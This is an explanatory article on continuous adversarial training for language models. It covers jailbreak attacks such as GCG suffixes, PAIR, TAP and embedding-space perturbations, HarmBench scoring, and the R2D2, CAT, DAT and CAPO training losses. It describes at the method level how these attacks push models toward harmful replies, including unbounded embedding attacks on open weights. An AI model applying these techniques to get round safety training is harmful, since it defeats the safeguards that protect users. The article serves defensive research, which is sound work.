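# Continuous Adversarial Training for Language Models: How It Works, What It Protects Against and What It Costs

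## Adversarial training for language models: the background

Continuous adversarial training is a method for making language models harder to trick into giving harmful answers. During a short extra round of training, a program converts a harmful request into the lists of numbers the model computes with, then shifts those numbers slightly to make a harmful answer more likely. It then adjusts the model to refuse anyway. The program computes new shifts at every training step, so they always target the current model.

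The method belongs to a family of defences called adversarial training, which researchers first developed for image classifiers. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) brought the method to chat models under the name CAT, and most later work builds on that version. Its main attraction is that it takes far less computation than the older approach, which has to find adversarial text to train on. Researchers have since studied how far protection against shifted numbers carries over to attacks that people can type, and how much usefulness the model loses in training. Nearly all the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from open models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so it is only indirect evidence about the largest commercial systems.

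### Tokens, embeddings and refusals

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is several. The model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens. Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has 32,000 of them. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, building the answer token by token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the tokens before it. Attacks and defences both work by raising or lowering the probability of particular answers.

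Before its first layer, the model replaces each token with an embedding, which is a vector of numbers (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2). Only 32,000 points in that 4,096-dimensional space correspond to tokens, but the model can compute on any point in it, such as one halfway between the embeddings of two words. Continuous adversarial training relies on the model's ability to process vectors that don't correspond to any text.

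Developers first train a model to predict the next token on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen dataset to change its behaviour. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the two usual fine-tuning techniques. Instruction tuning trains the model on tasks phrased as instructions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback steers it towards answers that human annotators prefer. Refusal training uses the same techniques to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give the harmful answer anyway. In an early jailbreak of ChatGPT, users posed as researchers who needed examples of what a language model should never say.

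### Attacks and how researchers score them

Researchers have since automated the search for jailbreaks, and a handful of attacks recur in evaluations of adversarial training. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced one of them, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG appends to the request a suffix of tokens, often gibberish, that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The attacker needs the model's weights and a lot of computation to find a suffix, but suffixes built on small open models can also work on other models. Zou and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of several suffixes worked, and by that measure they succeeded on 86.6% of 388 requests with GPT-3.5 and on 2.1% with Claude 2.

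PAIR, TAP and PAP produce fluent prose instead, because a second language model rewrites the request. PAIR revises the wording over several rounds based on the target's answers. TAP does the same along many branches at once, and PAP uses a set of persuasion strategies, so it needs little compute. An attacker can use all three just by sending messages to the target. AutoDAN is a genetic search that starts from jailbreaks written by people and repeatedly generates variants, keeping the most effective. Best-of-N sends many randomly altered versions of a request until one gets through, so the compute it needs grows with the number of tries. Human-written jailbreaks are fixed templates that circulate online and need no computation.

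The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. It depends on which requests the researchers try and on who decides whether an answer is harmful. Most papers on continuous adversarial training use the HarmBench benchmark (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) for both. HarmBench contains 510 harmful requests, 400 of them text only and 110 with images, in seven subject areas such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and misinformation. A hundred of the text requests come with a passage of context, and another hundred ask for copyrighted material. Developers may not tune a defence on the 410 requests reserved for testing.

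A fine-tuned Llama 2 model classifies most of the answers, and its labels matched human labels 93.2% of the time. It counts a clear attempt as a success even if, say, the code contains errors, so that a model does not look safe merely because it is incompetent. Mazeika and colleagues also fixed the answer length at 512 tokens, after finding that length alone could change the success rates in earlier evaluations by up to 30%.

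Running the attacks takes a lot of computation, so many papers use only a small part of the set. Xhonneux and colleagues tested on the first 40 requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points, and a five-point gap between two defences is a difference of two requests.

### The min-max formula

Adversarial training began with a discovery about image classifiers. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify a picture. Many defences followed, and Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, recall that later evaluations broke most of them, often with attacks that already existed when the defence came out. Adversarial training held up better. Its standard statement comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models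 Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and for a training set of n images it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in S}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The formula describes a search for the weights that work best when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. x is an image, y its correct label and θ the weights of the network; the subscript i numbers the images from 1 to n. The loss L grows as the network's output gets further from the correct label. The perturbation δ is a change to the image, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance all those that alter no pixel by more than a small amount ε, the perturbation radius. The inner maximum is the highest loss that a permitted change can cause. The sum, divided by n, averages this loss over all the images, and the outer minimum is the smallest average that any choice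 of weights can achieve.

In practice, training alternates between the two parts. To approximate the maximum, a program computes how the loss responds to each pixel, moves the image a little in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls it back if it has left S. After repeating this inner step a few times, the program updates the weights on the altered image, which is one outer step. A few inner steps are not guaranteed to come close to the true worst case, but when Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several images, it always ended at a similar loss. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their trained networks correctly classified 46% of small colour photographs and more than 89% of handwritten digits.

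Even a perfect solution would protect only against changes inside S. This restriction is natural for images, since the attack is meant to leave the picture looking the same. A person attacking a chat model can type whatever works and has no reason to stay close to an original input. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that adversarial training for chat models has to rule out certain outputs whatever the input, rather than make the network respond more smoothly to small changes, as it does for images. The inner problem becomes a search for the input that makes a harmful answer most likely, and the outer problem trains the model to refuse that input.

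Between the work on image classifiers and the work on chat models, researchers applied adversarial training to BERT, a 2018 Google model used mostly to classify text. Two methods from 2020, SMART and FreeLB, already applied the perturbation to embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues describe SMART as using attacks to smooth the model's behaviour across the embedding space, and FreeLB as training the model to give the same output under small shifts. Researchers designed both methods to improve performance on ordinary language tasks, not to prevent jailbreaks.

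### Why text is hard to attack

The inner steps work on images because a pixel can change by any amount, and the gradient (the rate at which the loss responds to each number in the input) shows which way to change it. But an attacker can only change a token by swapping it for another one, and the gradient gives at most a rough guess about which swap will help. The attacker therefore has to search through combinations of tokens, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 there are about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens.

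Carlini and colleagues tried the best text attacks available in mid-2023 on Vicuna, an open chat model, and none succeeded more than 8% of the time. They then tested the attacks on cases where brute-force search had shown that a successful input existed, and the attacks still failed to find it. The low success rates were therefore due to weak search and did not prove that the model was robust. Altered images easily made models that accept both images and text produce the forbidden text, which supported this explanation.

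These results had shown the need for a stronger search, and GCG, published a month later, provided one. It uses the gradient only to shortlist promising swaps, then runs the model on 512 of them and keeps the best one. Zou and colleagues repeated this for 500 steps, or about 256,000 runs of the model for one suffix. Mazeika and colleagues reported that finding a suffix for a model with 7 billion parameters takes 20 minutes on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor.

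Schwinn and colleagues, by comparison, attacked the embeddings. They shifted all the prompt's vectors at once, with no limit on the size of the shift. Llama 2 7B Chat began to comply with every request in the set, after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes. The resulting vectors match no words, so only someone who has the weights and can feed vectors in directly can use this attack. A developer who wants training material has that access.

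### R2D2, the first method to work on chat models

Text attacks take so much computation that the earliest attempts at adversarial training for language models did not include one. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, instead used human-written harmful prompts from an existing dataset, which made up a fifth of the examples in the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The success rate of optimised suffixes changed by less than 1%. When they also trained the model away from the harmful answers in the dataset, it degenerated into repeating one token for almost any prompt. Their set-up had the formula's outer minimum but not its inner maximum, because the prompts stayed the same as the model changed.

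R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which Mazeika and colleagues published together with HarmBench, restored the inner maximization to adversarial training. Xhonneux and colleagues call it the first adversarial training algorithm to improve the robustness of language models against a range of attacks. At about the same time, Ge and colleagues published a method that generated new attack prompts four times during training.

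A full GCG search at every training step was impractical, so R2D2 spreads the search over the whole run. It keeps a pool of 180 harmful requests, each with its own suffix. At each training step, it draws eight requests, improves their suffixes with five GCG steps against the model's current weights, and then updates the weights. The update makes the harmful answer less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, and it includes ordinary conversations to keep the model usable. The improved suffixes return to the pool, so the search resumes where it stopped when a request is drawn again. Every 50 training steps, R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes from becoming too similar.

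Over the 500 training steps that Mazeika and colleagues report, each request comes up about 22 times. Allowing for the resets, a typical suffix has been through a few dozen search steps when the model trains on it, compared with 500 in a full attack. Even so, GCG succeeded on only 5.9% of attempts against the resulting model, a version of Mistral 7B, compared with 30.2% against Llama 2 13B Chat, the next most robust model they tested. The improvement was smaller against PAIR and TAP, which rewrite the request instead of adding a gibberish suffix. In later tests, the model also refused many harmless requests.

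R2D2 was still slow despite the shortcuts. Before each weight update, it ran five GCG steps for each of eight requests, and each step required running the model on hundreds of candidate suffixes. The full run took 16 hours on eight A100s.

### Two meanings of "continuous"

The "continuous" in continuous adversarial training (CAT) describes the space in which the perturbation takes place, because embeddings can shift by any amount, however small, while tokens can only be exchanged. The word can be misread as "ongoing", which describes adversarial training that recomputes the attacks against the current weights throughout fine-tuning. CAT is also ongoing, since it computes new shifts of the embeddings at every training step. R2D2 is ongoing but not continuous in the mathematical sense, because its suffixes consist of real tokens. The training on human-written prompts that Jain and colleagues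 tried was neither ongoing nor mathematically continuous.

The names papers give these methods do not always reflect these differences. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), for example, uses "R2D2" for a procedure from Howe and colleagues that runs for four to seven rounds. Each round searches for attacks, adds them to a pool and trains for 200 steps, during which the attacks gradually go out of date. Results reported under that name do not apply to the original R2D2.

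Attacking in a continuous space and generating new attacks throughout training are separate properties, but the first makes the second practical. An attack on embeddings takes so few steps that CAT can start from scratch for every batch of requests, without R2D2's pool of partly optimized suffixes.

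## How the perturbation of the input is computed

The attack in CAT starts from a harmful request and a harmful reply, both taken from the training data. The reply usually opens by agreeing to help. Over several inner steps, the attack adjusts the perturbation added to the request's embeddings to make the model more likely to give this reply. The model's weights stay fixed until these steps are over.

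### The permitted shifts

Suppose the request x consists of n tokens, and E(x) is the sequence of their embeddings. A perturbation δ contains one shift δᵢ for each token, and each shift has as many numbers as an embedding. Xhonneux and colleagues permit every perturbation in the set

$$T(x)=\{\,\delta \;:\; \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon \ \text{ for every token } i\,\}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Each shifted embedding must stay inside a ball of radius ε centred on the original embedding. Every token has its own ball, so a longer request gives the attack more room. In Llama 2 7B, a request of 20 tokens gives it 81,920 numbers to adjust.

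Unlike GCG, the continuous attack adds no tokens, so the request keeps its length while every embedding in it moves a little. Within the permitted set, the program looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful reply ŷ most likely:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\delta\in T(x)}\ \log p_\theta\big(\hat y \mid E(x)+\delta\big)$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product of the reply's token probabilities into a sum, which is easier to work with. It doesn't change which perturbation is best.

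### One inner step

Each inner step begins with a forward pass, in which the model processes the shifted request followed by the harmful reply and computes how likely that reply is. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which shows for every number in every embedding whether raising it would make the reply more or less likely. The program adds a fixed amount α, the step size, to each number that should rise and subtracts α from each number that should fall. If a token's shift has become longer than ε, the program shrinks it back to length ε without changing its direction. This last operation is the projection, written Π below:

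$$\delta_i^{(t+1)}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big[\delta_i^{(t)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta_i}\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^{(t)})\big)\Big],\qquad \Pi_\varepsilon(u)=u\cdot\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert u\rVert_2}\Big)$$

Xhonneux and colleagues write the update without the projection Π, which the definition of the permitted set implies. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gives the full loop, which starts from a shift of zero and projects each token's shift separately after every step.

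In a two-dimensional example, a request consists of one token with the embedding (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The radius and the step size are both 0.1, and the shift starts at zero. Suppose the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), so the harmful reply becomes more likely if the first number grows and the second shrinks. Multiplying the gradient's signs, +1 and −1, by the step size gives a shift of (0.1, −0.1). Its length is about 0.141, which exceeds the radius, so the projection multiplies both numbers by 0.1/0.141, or about 0.707. The shift becomes roughly (0.071, −0.071), and the model receives the embedding (0.671, 0.729) in the next forward pass.

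The gradient also gives an estimate of the step's effect. The log-probability of the reply rises by about 0.5 × 0.071 + 0.2 × 0.071, or 0.05, which makes the reply about 5% more likely. On a real request, tens of thousands of numbers contribute to this sum instead of two.

Suppose the gradient at the new point is (0.3, 0.1). Both signs are positive, so the second step takes the shift to (0.171, 0.029). The projection then shrinks it to about (0.099, 0.017), which is as long as the shift after the first step but points in a different direction. Once a shift reaches the edge of its ball, later steps mostly move it along the edge to find a better direction.

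### Why the update uses only the sign

The signed update comes from the embedding attack of Schwinn and colleagues, who used it without projection. The size of the gradient can vary greatly between requests, and a step proportional to the gradient would vary just as much. Taking the sign makes every number move by exactly α, regardless of the gradient's size. The attack also worked without the sign, but it needed about ten times as many iterations.

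Fu and Wang solve the same problem by dividing each token's gradient by its length, which keeps the gradient's direction and makes every step equally long. In the example above, their first step would be (0.093, −0.037). Its length is 0.1, so it needs no projection, and the estimated gain is 0.054 instead of 0.049. The gain is larger because the gradient points in the steepest direction, while the signed step deviates from it by treating large and small entries alike.

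The two kinds of step also differ in length. A signed step changes every number in the embedding by α, so its length is α times the square root of the number of dimensions, or 64α in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B. Xhonneux and colleagues used a step size of 0.0001 for this model, which moves an embedding by 0.0064 per step and by at most 0.064 over their ten steps. If the permitted radius ε were larger than that, the attack could not reach it, and the step size would limit the perturbation instead. Fu and Wang's steps have length 0.01 in any number of dimensions, so their attack can reach its radius of 0.05 in five of its ten steps.

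### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An attack on an image classifier usually doesn't aim for a particular wrong label. In *MIXAT* (2025), which introduced a method that combines continuous perturbations with paraphrased requests, Dékány and colleagues distinguish untargeted attacks, which make the correct answer less likely, from targeted attacks, which make one chosen wrong answer more likely. The inner maximum in the standard adversarial training formula is untargeted because it raises the loss on the correct label. This works for a classifier with ten labels because any probability the correct label loses must go to the wrong ones.

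A chat model has no such short list of answers. If the attack only made "Sorry, I can't do that" less likely, the model might refuse in other words or produce nonsense, and neither would be a jailbreak. The attack therefore needs a particular harmful reply as its target. The target can be short, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. Schwinn and colleagues relied on this tendency and optimized only for an affirmative reply.

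Because the perturbation is chosen to make one particular harmful reply as likely as possible, a different perturbation might do more to bring out another harmful answer. CAT also uses the same perturbation to train the refusal, although it is not necessarily the one that makes a refusal least likely. Xhonneux and colleagues considered computing a second perturbation against the refusal, which would have required more computation, but left this for future work.

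Untargeted attacks still make sense when there is no harmful reply to aim at. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) applied a continuous attack to GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to study how adversarial training changes a model's internal workings. The attack shifted the embeddings of ordinary web text to make the model worse at predicting the next token. Xhonneux and colleagues also describe an early form of latent adversarial training as untargeted. Latent adversarial training perturbs hidden layers instead of embeddings.

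### How large the radius is

Models differ in the length of their token embeddings, so the same ε can be a small shift in one model and a large one in another. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set ε as a fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings. A fraction of 0.05 gives a radius of 0.05 when the average length is 1, and a radius of 1 when it is 20. Elimadi does the same with fractions of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1, averaging over the tokens in the current batch and excluding special tokens.

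As written, Fu and Wang's formula has no such scaling and applies the limit of 0.05 directly to the length of the shift. They used it for six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the same setting may have allowed relatively larger shifts in some models than in others. The attacks used in training were therefore not necessarily equally strong in papers that report the same ε.

The table lists the settings from these papers, including those for CAPO and distributional adversarial training (DAT). CAPO is a variant of CAT that trains on preferences between replies, without ordinary conversations as extra training data. DAT is a 2026 method described below.

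| Source and method | Model | Radius | Step size | Inner steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues, CAT | Gemma 2B, Phi-3-mini | 0.1 or 0.3 (relative) | 0.001 | 10 |
| Xhonneux and colleagues, CAT | Zephyr 7B | 0.075 (relative) | 0.0001 | 10 |
| Xhonneux and colleagues, CAT | Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B | 0.05 (relative) | 0.0001 | 10 |
| Xhonneux and colleagues, CAPO | Gemma 2B | 0.1 (relative) | 0.001 | 10 |
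| Xhonneux and colleagues, CAPO | Phi-3-mini | 0.05 (relative) | 0.001 | 10 |
| Fu and Wang, CAT | Six models, 2B to 8B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Hu and colleagues, DAT | Llama 3 8B | None | 0.1 | 20 |
| Hu and colleagues, DAT | Qwen2.5 14B | None | 0.1 | 40 |

The first row has two radii because Xhonneux and colleagues' paper is inconsistent. Its main text gives 0.1 for both Gemma and Phi-3-mini, but the appendix table of CAT settings gives 0.3 for both. The CAPO table gives 0.1 for Gemma and 0.05 for Phi-3-mini, so the figure in the main text matches only the CAPO run on Gemma. The two CAT radii differ by a factor of three, which is large compared with the differences between the other models, and it isn't clear from the paper alone which one produced the published CAT results.

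Training with a larger radius exposes the model to stronger attacks. In Elimadi's experiments, the attack raised the average prediction loss by 1.64 in a model that had only continued its ordinary training. In models trained with equal weight on perturbed and unperturbed text, the increase was 0.49, 0.41 and 0.36 as the training radius grew from 0.05 to 0.1. Most of the benefit came with the smallest radius. The models were small and the attacks untargeted, so these results are weak evidence about refusals. Larger radii can also make a chat model less useful. Fu and Wang found that CAT on Qwen2.5 7B was very sensitive to the radius.

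### Training without a radius

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) removed the limit on the perturbation's size. Their method, DAT, applies CAT to harmful prompts sampled from a diffusion language model, a type of text generator that can produce a prompt to fit a given reply. They set the radius to infinity (ten million in practice), so only the number of inner steps limited the attack and they had one fewer setting to tune.

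In practice, the limit also depends on the step size. With CAT's signed update and no projection, each number in an embedding can move by at most the step size times the number of steps. For DAT, this maximum is 2 on Llama 3 8B and 4 on Qwen2.5 14B. With Xhonneux and colleagues' settings for Llama 2 7B, it is 0.001.

Hu and colleagues also removed the radius from the version of CAT they compared with DAT, so their "CAT" results do not describe the 2024 method exactly. Both methods used 20 inner steps on Llama 3 8B, but on Qwen2.5 14B, CAT used 20 and DAT used 40. Since the number of steps controls the strength of the attack, DAT trained against stronger perturbations on Qwen, and the comparison on that model does not isolate the effect of DAT's new prompts.

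Removing the radius has a precedent in work on text classifiers. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) compared several radii for adversarial training against attacks that swap words for similar ones. Earlier methods usually set a very small radius, such as 0.01. A radius of 1 was large enough to have the same effect as no projection, and both settings gave the highest accuracy on clean text and under attack. The classifiers only had to assign labels, so the result doesn't show that a chat model would keep its abilities if trained without a radius.

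*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) examined embedding attacks that had succeeded without any limit and found that the shifted vectors had almost the same length and direction as the originals. The paper concluded that limiting distance gives little control over an attack's strength. Its tests instead restricted how many dimensions the attack could change. For Gemma 2 9B, whose embeddings have 3,584 dimensions, one setting allowed changes to the same 112 dimensions in every token. Without such a restriction, the attacks almost always succeeded against every defence tested.

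But vectors that look nearly identical by these measures can still lie outside CAT's ball. Direction is usually compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. In the worked example, the first step moved the embedding by the full radius of 0.1, yet the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is still 0.995. For two vectors of equal length, a similarity of 0.99 means a shift of 14% of their length, which is more than the 5 to 10% allowed in Xhonneux and colleagues' main text. Successful attacks can therefore stay "very close" to the original embeddings and still be further from them than any perturbation used in training.

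### Why a user cannot send these vectors

The shifted vectors generally don't match any token in the vocabulary, so a user who can only send text cannot produce them.

Converting the shifted vectors back to text by rounding each one to the nearest token would not help much either. If every other token's embedding is more than twice the radius away, the nearest token is the one the vector started from, so rounding returns the original request. An attack without a radius can move a vector far enough to change its nearest token, but replacing the vector with that token's embedding would still undo part of the optimized shift.

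Schwinn and colleagues point out that a perturbation computed on an open model, unlike a GCG suffix, can't be used directly on a closed one, because different models have different embedding spaces.

The restriction to text does not protect open models, since anyone with the weights can run the loop described above and ignore the radius. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the loop on their own models, the adversarially trained ones resisted the attack better than the originals as long as it stayed within the training radius. Without that limit, the attack made the target reply almost certain in every model.

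## The loss the model is trained on

After the inner steps, the program keeps the perturbation fixed and updates the model's weights to reduce a loss. CAT's loss has three terms. The towards term makes a refusal of the perturbed request more likely, the away term makes the harmful reply less likely, and the utility term preserves the model's answers to ordinary requests. R2D2 had already combined these aims. Later work has changed the limits on the terms, the method of preserving ordinary answers and the weight of each training example.

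### The three terms of CAT

In full, Xhonneux and colleagues minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)\in D}\Big[-\alpha_t\log p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)+\alpha_a\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)\Big]-\alpha_u\,\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\in D_u}\big[\log p_\theta(v\mid u)\big]$$

Here y is the refusal, ŷ is the harmful reply and δ* is the perturbation from the inner steps. The pair (u, v) is an ordinary request and its answer, and 𝔼 is an average over a dataset. The three α's weight the towards, away and utility terms. The model receives perturbed embeddings in the first two terms and ordinary text in the last.

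Without the utility term, the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything. Mazeika and colleagues found that R2D2 needed the term for this reason. The model could also reach a low loss if the towards term were missing, by giving any reply other than the harmful one, including gibberish like the repeated token in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

The case for the away term is less obvious, because making the refusal very likely also makes the harmful reply unlikely: if the refusal has a probability of 99%, all other replies share the remaining 1%. But while the refusal is still unlikely, its probability can grow at the expense of harmless replies without reducing that of the harmful one. The away term is useful here because it lowers the harmful reply's probability directly. Xhonneux and colleagues did not remove the terms one at a time, so their experiments don't show how much each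 contributes.

The towards and away terms each had a weight of 0.5 and the utility term had a weight of 1, the same as in R2D2. Each batch of 64 examples contained 56 ordinary conversations and 8 harmful requests. The conversations came from UltraChat200k, a public dataset of instructional dialogues. The formula averages each dataset separately, so the larger share of conversations gives the model a wider sample of ordinary conversations at each update without giving the utility term more weight.

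The refusal is always the same sentence, "Sorry, I can't do that." This saves the work of writing refusals, but the towards term then treats a politer or more informative refusal as no better than any other reply. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead had Llama 2 write a separate refusal for each harmful request.

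### Why the away term needs a limit

The towards loss reaches its minimum of zero when the refusal is certain, but the away loss has no minimum, because the logarithm of a probability keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. A model can therefore keep reducing its total loss by making an already negligible harmful reply even less likely. Without weighting, cutting the harmful reply's probability from 10% to 1% lowers the loss by 2.3, as does raising the refusal's probability from 10% to 100%. Cutting the harmful reply's probability from 0.001% to 0.0001% also lowers the loss by 2.3, although it hardly makes the model any safer.

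Xhonneux and colleagues saw this in preliminary experiments. The away term tended to dominate, and models that pushed it too far stopped answering harmless requests. The towards term caused similar problems. They therefore gave both terms a cut-off c, below which a further fall in the loss counts for only a thousandth as much:

$$L=\begin{cases}L' & \text{if } L'\ge c\\ 0.999\,c+0.001\,L' & \text{if } L'<c\end{cases}$$

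L′ is the loss before the cut-off and L is the loss after it. The formula above follows the paper's appendix, which describes clamping values below the threshold. The formula printed in the paper has the inequality reversed, which would nearly stop the training while the loss was still high.

The cut-off for the towards term is 0.5, which corresponds to a refusal probability of about 61%. The cut-off for the away term is −5, which corresponds to a harmful-reply probability of 0.7%, except on Llama 2 7B, where it is −7.5, or 0.06%. These percentages apply to whole replies because the loss formula does. If the program averages the loss over a reply's tokens, they apply to a typical token instead.

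R2D2's away term minimises −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harmful reply. This levels off at zero as p shrinks, so the term has little effect once the harmful reply is unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues tried it with continuous perturbations and could not find a model that was both robust and useful. But Sheshadri and colleagues used the same form in their latent adversarial training, and their models kept most of their abilities.

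The effect of this term depends heavily on whether p is the probability of a whole reply or of one token. If a reply has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 50%, the probability of the whole reply is about one in a million. Then 1 − p is already almost 1, so the term has almost no effect on the weights. Applying the term to each token separately avoids this problem.

### From CAT to CAPO

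When the towards and away terms have equal weights, together they depend only on the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful reply's, and Fu and Wang write them as the logarithm of that ratio. In this form, CAT's loss resembles preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of replies, one marked as better than the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which does this with a simple loss and no reinforcement learning. CAPO perturbs the request and trains on such pairs, with the refusal marked as better than the harmful reply.

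Preference optimisation balances the quality of the replies against the model's drift from its original behaviour. It measures drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. If g(y) is the score of a reply, p₀ the original model and β the price of drift, the objective is

$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[g(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

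The best solution multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(g(y)/β). For the refusal y and the harmful reply ŷ, this gives a margin over the original model of

$$h=\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}-\log\frac{p(\hat y)}{p_0(\hat y)}=\frac{g(y)-g(\hat y)}{\beta}$$

CAPO takes its score from identity preference optimisation (IPO), which *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced as an alternative to DPO. In IPO, a reply's score is the probability that a judge prefers it to a reply drawn at random from a pool. Suppose that half the pool is refusals and half is harmful replies, and that the judge always prefers a refusal to a harmful reply. A refusal wins every comparison with a harmful reply and half of those with another refusal, so its score is 3/4. A harmful reply's score is 1/4. The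 difference is 1/2, so the target margin is 1/(2β).

CAPO trains the model to reach this margin under attack by minimising the squared distance from it:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)\in D}\left[\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid E(x))}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid E(x))}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}\right]$$

With β = 0.25, the target margin is 2. The margin is a natural logarithm, so training aims to make the odds of the refusal against the harmful reply e², or about 7.4, times as high as in the original model. Xhonneux and colleagues used this β for Gemma. For Phi-3-mini, their text gives a β of 0.5, but their table gives 0.25. With β = 0.5, the target would be only about 2.7 times the original odds.

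A smaller β requires a larger margin, which makes the model more robust but less useful. In experiments on Gemma, the model trained with the smallest β scored about 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. The model trained with a β of 0.5 scored about 38%.

The paper's CAPO formula has a minus sign in front of the square. Minimising the loss as written would push the margin as far from its target as possible. The minus sign belongs in the DPO version, where the quantity inside is to be maximised. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the IPO loss without the minus sign, as an average of squares to minimise.

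### Why CAPO uses a squared loss

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so it has no finite target when one reply always wins. Azar and colleagues showed that the best solution in this case gives the losing reply zero probability, however strongly drift is penalised. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) likewise attributes over-optimisation in DPO to an implicit reward that has no upper limit and can outweigh the KL term. This applies to every pair in CAPO's training data, because the refusal always beats the harmful reply. The squared loss penalises a margin that is too large as much as one that is too small, and Xhonneux and colleagues switched off CAT's cut-offs when they used this loss.

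The drawback of this simplicity is that CAPO uses the same target for every request, whether the request is for an insult or a nerve agent. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO strengthens the training signal on pairs where the better reply is only slightly better and weakens it on pairs where the difference is large.

The target also depends on the original model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a model can reach an IPO loss of zero and still assign the worse reply a higher probability, if the original model's probabilities favored that reply strongly enough. Suppose the harmful reply is 100 times as likely as the refusal under the original model. CAPO's loss reaches zero once training shifts the odds toward the refusal by a factor of 7.4, which leaves the harmful reply about 14 times as likely.

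This suggests that CAPO should work best on models that already refuse plain harmful requests. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, reran CAPO on three models, and their results partly fit that prediction. Llama 2 7B complied with 2.5% of plain harmful requests before training and none afterwards. Mistral 7B's compliance fell only from 80% to 67.5%. Zephyr 7B's fell from 82.5% to 25%, so the original model's behaviour can't fully explain the results. CAT, whose target does not depend on the original model, brought both Mistral and Zephyr down to 2.5%.

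### Why the original model sees the clean request

In CAPO's loss, the model being trained receives the perturbed request and the original model receives the clean one. When Xhonneux and colleagues perturbed the request for both models, training with the DPO version became unstable. They suspect that the original model's probabilities on the clean request are roughly the ones the trained model should have.

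Suppose the original model prefers the refusal by 10 to 1 on the clean request, but an attack reverses this to 1 to 100. CAPO sets its target relative to the original model's preference on the clean request, so the target under attack is 74 to 1 in favour of the refusal. If it used the perturbed request instead, the target would be only 7.4 to 100, and the model could meet it while still preferring the harmful reply.

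The comparison with the original model is also why CAPO has no utility term. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that the loss implicitly keeps the KL divergence from the original model small and so prevents the trained model from refusing everything. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) gives a reason to doubt this. IPO controls the ratio between the probabilities of the two replies, but not either probability itself. If both replies become a thousand times less likely, the margin stays the same and other replies become more likely. CAPO also computes its loss only on harmful requests, so it doesn't directly penalise changes in the answers to harmless ones. Experiments are needed to find out how well those answers are preserved.

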